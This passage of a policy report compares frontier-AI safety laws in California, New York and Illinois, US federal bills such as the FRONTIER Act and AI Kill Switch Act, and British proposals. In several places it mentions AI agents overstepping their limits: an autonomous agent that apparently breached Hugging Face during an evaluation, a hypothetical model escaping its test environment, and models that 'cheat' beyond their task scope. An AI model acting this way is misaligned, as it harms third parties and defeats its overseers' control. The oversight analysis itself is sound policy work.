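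A company must comply with the framework it publishes, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague. Suppose one laboratory promises not to release a model that helps novices make a pathogen unless a classifier blocks at least 99% of harmful requests, and another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards in light of the assessed risk". An Attorney General could use one set of test results to prove a breach by the first laboratory, while the second could defend almost any release.

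Several things work against this. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare published frameworks, and a company has to justify removing a specific promise it has already made. New York's new office can also make rules requiring companies to report or publish more, such as information about an incident after it happens. That power covers disclosure and does not clearly allow the office to set safety standards.

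Developers have 30 days to publish a change to a framework, and no clause delays the change until it is published. The text therefore appears to allow a developer to loosen a safeguard, release a model the same day and explain the change a month later, provided that it makes no misleading statement about compliance in the meantime.

### Whether a state can stop a release

None of the three laws gives an official the power to block a release, withdraw a model from sale or halt a training run. Companies do not submit models for approval, and the state receives the transparency report at the same time as the public.

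Registration in New York and Illinois identifies large frontier developers and helps fund the regulator. It does not amount to a licence, because neither Act contains safety criteria on which the regulator could refuse it. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and contact people. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of costs. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should at least show who accepts that the law covers them.

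A company's framework can commit it to withhold a model in certain circumstances, but the remedy for breaking that commitment is still a fine, and the model can stay on the market while the case proceeds. An Attorney General might try to get a court order under broader laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows such orders against unlawful business practices, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. New York's Executive Law contains a similar power over repeated illegal acts in business. A developer would reply that the legislature chose a capped fine for these duties. That argument is untested but has some force, since SB 53 mentions court orders only to protect whistleblowers.

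### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide unredacted versions of what it has published and any other materials reasonably necessary, although it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act also allows redactions in the copy that state officials can request.

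Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as safety audits of frontier models. That description is generous, because an auditor could find that a developer fully complies with a weak framework. The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls. Still, outsiders currently have no way to check whether a company follows its framework, and an annual audit by someone entitled to see the documents would change that.

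Illinois does not license the auditors. California has set up a system for approving them but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

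The Act expressly rules out requiring any developer to use such an organization. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to take part is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A company may find an audit worth paying for, particularly if insurers begin to ask for one.

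The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version applied to audits required by state statute, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1405*. Under that version, the registry would do little about frontier models, since no California law requires an audit of them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that a July 2025 version, which also let the public report misconduct by auditors, would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

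The two states' efforts could still complement each other. Illinois will need competent auditors from January 2028, and California must publish its criteria by the same date. A body designated by California could sell its services to developers subject to the Illinois law, although that law gives the designation no special standing.

### Which laboratories the states can reach

A state can enforce these duties against a developer only if its statute covers the developer's conduct and its courts have jurisdiction over the developer.

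New York's territorial clause covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even "in part" in the state, so having some researchers in a Manhattan office is probably enough, and so is offering a chatbot to New Yorkers. Illinois uses the same words for registration but sets no territorial limit on its other duties. California's SB 53 has no territorial limit either, but the state's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature makes that clear.

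Under the US Constitution, a company can face any claim in a state where it is headquartered or incorporated. In other states, the claim must relate to its own dealings there, such as selling subscriptions to residents. This is no obstacle for most leading American laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and sell or offer their products in New York and Illinois.

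Google DeepMind is a slightly harder case because its main office is in London. Its parent's revenue puts it well over the $500 million threshold, but the statutes count affiliates only when measuring revenue, and the duties fall on whoever trained the model. If a British subsidiary trained a model and used it only in Britain, the states would have little basis for regulating it. Google releases its Gemini models in all three states, so this matters only for models it doesn't release.

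Meta has often published the weights of its models for anyone to download. The laws count this as deployment because their definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. Releasing a model for free therefore does not exempt a company from the transparency report. xAI, which makes Grok, trains its largest models in Tennessee but offers them to users in all three states. It merged in 2025 with the social network X, whose revenue counts towards the threshold.

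The laws' wording also covers Chinese developers, since none exempts foreign companies, but in practice the states would find it much harder to enforce against them. A laboratory is covered only if it has crossed 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has. The Acts give state officials no special power to inspect training records, so they would have to rely on an Attorney General's general powers of investigation, which are hard to use in China. A large company such as Alibaba has enough revenue to qualify, but a smaller one may not. If a developer sells access to Americans, a state court probably has jurisdiction, but collecting a fine would be hard if the company has no American assets. A developer that only posts its weights on a public website has a weaker connection to New York or Illinois.

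American companies that distribute those weights do not take on these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm that only hosts, licenses or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A firm that modifies someone else's model also seems to be exempt, because California and New York define a frontier developer as a person that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A Chicago start-up that downloads a Chinese model and adds 10^24 operations is far below that figure. A Chinese frontier model could therefore be widely available in America without anyone in the country owing any of these duties for it.

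### How far the states copied one another

Much of the text of the three statutes is the same word for word. New York's and Illinois's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident reproduce California's almost exactly, and all three list the ten framework topics in the same order. MultiState reports that New York's law originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, and that the amendment adopted California's definition of covered models.

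The New York and Illinois texts show signs of copying from California's. New York moved the duty to send summaries of internal-use risk from the transparency section to the reporting section, but the clause that keeps those summaries confidential still refers to the transparency section, where California has the duty. The error will probably do no harm, though a determined litigant could use it. In Illinois, an earlier bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799*, used California's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and replaced California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, with "ILCompute".

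The final Illinois law takes its framework, transparency report and whistleblower provisions from California, and its 72-hour deadline, registration, daily $1,000 penalty and higher fines for repeated violations from New York. Illinois added the audit. A developer can therefore write one framework for all three states, and can use one incident procedure if it always works to the tightest deadline.

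As the three states' laws have converged, they have also come to share the same gaps. None of their definitions of an incident covers a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, and all three laws limit fines to companies above the revenue threshold. Copying another state's text makes compliance easier for companies, but the legislature gives up the chance to try a different rule.

The statutes also differ in what a possible federal reporting rule could replace. California and New York allow their regulators to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of state incident reports, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its entire Act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's own.

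## What the bills before the US Congress would require

As of 1 December 2026, Congress had enacted no statute requiring frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk. The two most detailed proposals, both introduced on 23 July 2026, were still in House committees. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action after its referral to two committees that day. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared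 Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its threshold of 10^26 training operations and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. It sorts companies above the threshold by size, based on what each company and its affiliates earned, and what they spent on developing AI, over the previous 36 months.

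| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, summaries of risk from internal use, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organization |

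The spending test covers companies that California's revenue test misses. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on its models and earned $60 million over three years would count as a large developer under the bill but not in California. A laboratory with no sales would still avoid the middle tier, but it would have to meet the basic duties and could be fined for neglecting them, which none of the three state laws allows.

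The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of this system, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring that company under the Act. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model individually.

### What the developers would owe

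Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, often called a model card, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the results of each catastrophic risk assessment made under the company's safety framework. The smallest developers would not have to write a framework, so their reports may contain little about risk. The ban on false statements would be narrower than the states' ban, covering only these reports and only statements that the company knows to be inaccurate or misleading.

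A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework on nine topics, which overlap heavily with the states' ten. As in the states, the developer would write its own framework and could change it. Importantly, the Under Secretary would also have to issue regulations within 180 days that set minimum requirements for frameworks, and review those regulations every year. No state official clearly has the power to set such requirements. "Minimum requirements" could mean a demanding standard for safeguards or merely more topics to cover. The fines apply to violations of section 4 of the bill, but the regulations come under section 3, so a developer whose framework covered all nine topics but fell short of the regulations could argue that it owed no fine.

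The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois and likewise checks only whether the company has followed its own framework. The auditor must be technically competent but does not need a licence.

The bill's biggest improvement on the state laws is its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would therefore have to report the theft of the unused model described in the previous section, and probably also the case of the model that escapes its test environment and does $10 million of damage. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

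Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that publishes its framework 90 days late could be fined $90 million. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in to receive the reports can sue and ask a court to order compliance. Operating without registration costs $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York and Illinois.

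The bill provides much less for the officials who would have to do all this. It creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition and contains no appropriation, and the fees it collects from developers cover only the cost of registration. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would give $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. That bill is probably the broader Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Without similar funding, the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of technical rules within 180 days, using whatever staff the department could spare.

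### Licensed verifiers

For the very large developers, a licensed independent verification organization would judge the quality of the framework, which an audit does not do. It would also assess the company's governance and safeguards. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models, and the organization would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple expected-value reading, suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $300 billion, and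 it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend on the verifier's judgement. The definition also allows a company to count its profits and its customers' convenience as benefits that offset a risk to everyone.

At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The company would have to send the Under Secretary a report containing this opinion within 30 days of receiving the findings. If a new capability made an earlier favourable finding untenable, the verifier would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

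It is less clear what happens if the company declines to make the corrections. It would break the law by failing to respond or by misrepresenting its response, but no clause expressly requires it to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the phrase appears next to "loss of license" and may apply only to the verifiers. If so, a very large developer could receive two reports a year concluding that its safeguards are inadequate and keep selling the model, as long as the danger was not imminent.

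Licensing the verifiers would also take time. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 30 June. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first verifier in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so a reluctant Under Secretary could postpone the duty to hire a verifier indefinitely.

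### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No American state official has this power. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours.

The Secretary may first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. If the company receives this order on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days, by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so the Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

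No court may review the provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. After that, the federal district court in Washington can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Defying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by releasing a smaller copy.

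The threshold is high because an imminent catastrophe is hard to demonstrate before the event, and the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also describes the section as the exclusive means for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, and the bill's text expressly includes the President. A future administration therefore could not use a general emergency statute if the procedure proved too slow.

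### Trahan's November outline

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but she had not released any bill text by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen the duty to report incidents. Companies would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement, and submit it to audit. The bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

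The July bill already covers internal use through the quarterly summaries and the verifiers' assessments, but neither is designed for a model that writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor. The AI Act's research exclusion may also leave such use unregulated in Europe. A specific duty would at least require companies to disclose how much of their research they had handed over to AI. How much an auditor could verify depends on definitions that do not yet exist, starting with what counts as "little" human involvement.

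### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to order them to do so. It does not require frameworks or audits. The text Lieu posted covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if the operator offers them to third parties and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If those words mean the particular system, a model released this year earned nothing last year, so its operator could not be covered until next year. DHS could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then annually.

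A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could order a proportionate response to an incident, from limiting the system's speed to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, and DHS would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

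| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; none needed for loss of control |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit in the text |
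| First appeal | Hearing and ruling within 30 days of the request | Ruling within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Under one bill, Commerce could act before any harm occurred, but only with evidence of a looming catastrophe. Under the other, DHS could act on much less, but only after an incident. Parts of the DHS trigger are very broad. "Loss of control" includes a system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in any "high-stakes context", which might describe a hospital chatbot that ignores its script. The bill allows only a proportionate response, but the reporting duty would still apply.

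It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may include the breach most closely associated with the bill. On 21 July, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the breach to the bill. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The posted text has a drafting date of 13 July, so the sponsors probably did not write it with this breach in mind.

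DHS could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which has no such limit, and DHS would still face the problem that the model was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act has no testing exclusion for loss of control, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the incident as a reason to support the Act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

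If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the statute authorizing it expressly mentions section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. DHS would still have clear authority over incidents that don't pose such a risk, but its authority over those that do would be doubtful.

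### Private verification or agency review

The main dispute over the federal design is who should judge whether a model is safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that by using private verifiers the bill draws on the expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives of the AI industry's specialists. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promoted the verification model, also endorsed the bill. It reports taking no money from corporations, including frontier labs, but it has an interest in the success of its own idea.

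The capacity argument for private verifiers is strong, because an agency would have to compete for staff with laboratories that can pay far more. A private verifier can set its own salaries and change its methods without a new regulation. The argument from competitive incentives is weaker, because the developer chooses its verifier. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, expects the bill to cover only a "handful" of companies, and the top tier would be smaller still, so a verifier that lost one client for being strict might lose a quarter of its income.

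The bill requires the Under Secretary to refuse a licence to any verifier that cannot show independence from the AI industry, and to revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. However, a licensed verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no insurer would cover a firm against a billion-dollar disaster at an affordable price, but this immunity leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only deterrent against lax verification.

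The sponsors have reduced the role of private verification since the June draft. That draft required every large developer to hire a verifier, and CAISI would have issued the licences, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the July version but called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the July version the strongest federal proposal to date and asked for clearer auditing provisions.

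Under agency review, public officials examine the model themselves. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented cloud computing. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to review before release. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

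Supporters of agency review can point out that a government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for business and can use classified knowledge about weapons that private firms lack. It also sees evidence from every laboratory, so it can notice when one company's tests are weaker than others', and Congress can question its officials in public. However, review before release could delay harmless models for months if the agency is short of staff. An administration could also use its approval power to speed up a friendly company's model or hold back a critic's, and this would be hard to prove because approval involves technical judgement.

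The FRONTIER Act combines private assessment in ordinary times with government orders in an emergency. Its weak point is that the verifier can only make recommendations when a safeguard is deficient but catastrophe is not imminent, which covers a wide range of situations. Letting the Under Secretary enforce those recommendations would close much of this gap without requiring the government to build its own testing laboratory.

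### Powers the federal government already has

Export controls are the most important federal power already in use. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that a week later it added the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms to its list of restricted companies. These controls affect Chinese laboratories that a state attorney general could hardly reach, but only by limiting the computing power they can obtain. They do not require any laboratory, Chinese or American, to test a model or report an incident.

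Commerce can apply the same law to AI models. In January 2025 it extended licensing to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Just before companies had to comply in May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule, but it still has the power to control weights. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a control on weights could affect a laboratory's own staff. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. These powers exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and using them to enforce safety standards at home would stretch that purpose.

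The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that allows the President to direct industry for national defence, came closer to a safety duty. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His White House issued an executive order on AI security in 2026, shortly before the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). An executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and can bind companies only where Congress has delegated the power.

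Even without an AI statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a laboratory for deceptive business practices if it advertises safeguards it does not use. A laboratory could avoid this risk by making no promises about its safeguards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and described the arrangement as self-policing. Some of these commitments resemble the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Five of the six companies train frontier models, so the accord covers American laboratories well.

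Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Congress did not pass it and no agency has issued it as a regulation, so officials cannot fine a company for ignoring it and courts cannot order a company to comply. A developer that failed to hire an auditor would owe up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, while under the Accord it would only be expected to explain why. A signatory can also leave the Accord, or keep its auditor but limit what the auditor sees, much as Anthropic rewrote its own policy when it no longer wanted to promise a pause.

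The FTC's power over deception gives the Accord a little legal force. A company that falsely tells customers it complies might be making a deceptive claim. Enforcement would punish the false statement but would not put the missing safeguard in place.

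## What British law and international agreements require

As of early December 2026, neither British law nor any international agreement required a frontier developer to assess or limit catastrophic risk. Britain's governing party promised such a law in 2024, but the government now wants to settle international principles first. The only treaty on AI leaves each state to decide what private companies must do.

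### The British promise since 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The previous Conservative government had preferred a non-binding approach but said it might consider binding measures later, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, repeated the intention to legislate. But none of its 40 legislative initiatives was an AI bill, which the law firm Pinsent Masons called unexpected.

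Ministers planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report. In June 2025 the government postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright. That probably made the law harder to pass, because ministers were already in a bitter dispute with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train AI. By September 2025 the government had not published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

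The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, covered cybersecurity, digital IDs and facial recognition but again contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in a written answer in February that the government believed regulators should oversee nearly all AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under this approach, the medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator checks a system that approves loans. The approach works less well for general-purpose models, because no British regulator is responsible for a model before someone builds a product on it.

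Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The definition contains no computing threshold, so a company could not tell in advance whether a planned model would be illegal. In practice, the bill would therefore depend mostly on its power to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system.

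*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the ban but said it was exploring narrower action on national security. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it, and few such bills become law without government help. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November.

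In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI policy, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November to the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree on those principles, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at their November 2027 summit, but he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. 10 Downing Street's account of the speech,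 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announces a Cabinet committee on AI and mentions no frontier bill. If ministers wait for the summit, they will have about 20 months to pass a law before the next general election, due by August 2029.

### What a British law might contain

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the most detailed plan for a British law. The cross-party committee identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to obtain a model for testing, require incident reports or stop a dangerous release. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

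The bill would create a new regulator, separate from AISI. Under the committee's proposal, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled. The safeguards would apply during development. Companies would also have to report near misses, which the American state laws largely do not require.

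These powers would be stronger than those in any of the laws or bills described so far. The European Commission has no express power to halt a training run, and the US Commerce Secretary could do so under the FRONTIER Act only if a catastrophe were imminent. But the committee can only recommend these powers. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its reply should come by mid-January 2027. It gave a discouraging reply to a similar proposal on 20 November, when it answered a September call for comprehensive AI legislation from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators.

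### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could apply to AI developers sooner. It updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires those companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October 2026, and on 1 December it still said it "will pass" the bill.

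Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026) criticises it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would allow ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the bill does too little. He writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

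Both accounts could be right if the clause gives ministers broad powers but leaves the duties to later regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, which supports this reading. Developers would then have few or no duties until ministers made those regulations.

The bill is also limited to network security. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a British water company's systems, the government could probably investigate the developer. The bill would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen unless the model also caused a cyber incident. It might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach either, because Hugging Face doesn't run an essential service in Britain.

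Sobel tried to add an emergency power to the same bill. His amendment, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would apply when ministers had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used by a data centre had helped to compromise important networks. Data centres are a sensible target because the government can send officials to a building in Britain even if a foreign company rents the computers inside. The government has rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

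### What the AI Security Institute can do

AISI, founded in 2023, is a research body within government. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and advises ministers on the results. Its budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI also publishes research, including work on models that "cheat" by pursuing a task outside the scope they were given.

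But AISI is not a regulator, and it has access to models only because companies allow it. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment is worse than their own. If AISI found that a model could break into corporate networks unaided, its scientists could tell the company and ministers, and could publish the finding if the terms of access allowed it. They could not delay the release or demand a second test after the company had added a safeguard.

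Access can also stop without explanation. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A month later, AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This suggests that Washington has some influence over which foreign officials test American models. Britain could do little about a refusal because no statute requires the companies to cooperate.

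Because AISI has no formal powers, it can change its tests without amending a regulation, and companies may be more candid with scientists who cannot fine them. This is a good reason to give enforcement powers to a separate regulator, as the Commons committee proposes. AISI's findings already influence policy. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, although it was highly uncertain about this, and Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques.

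### Jurisdiction over Google DeepMind

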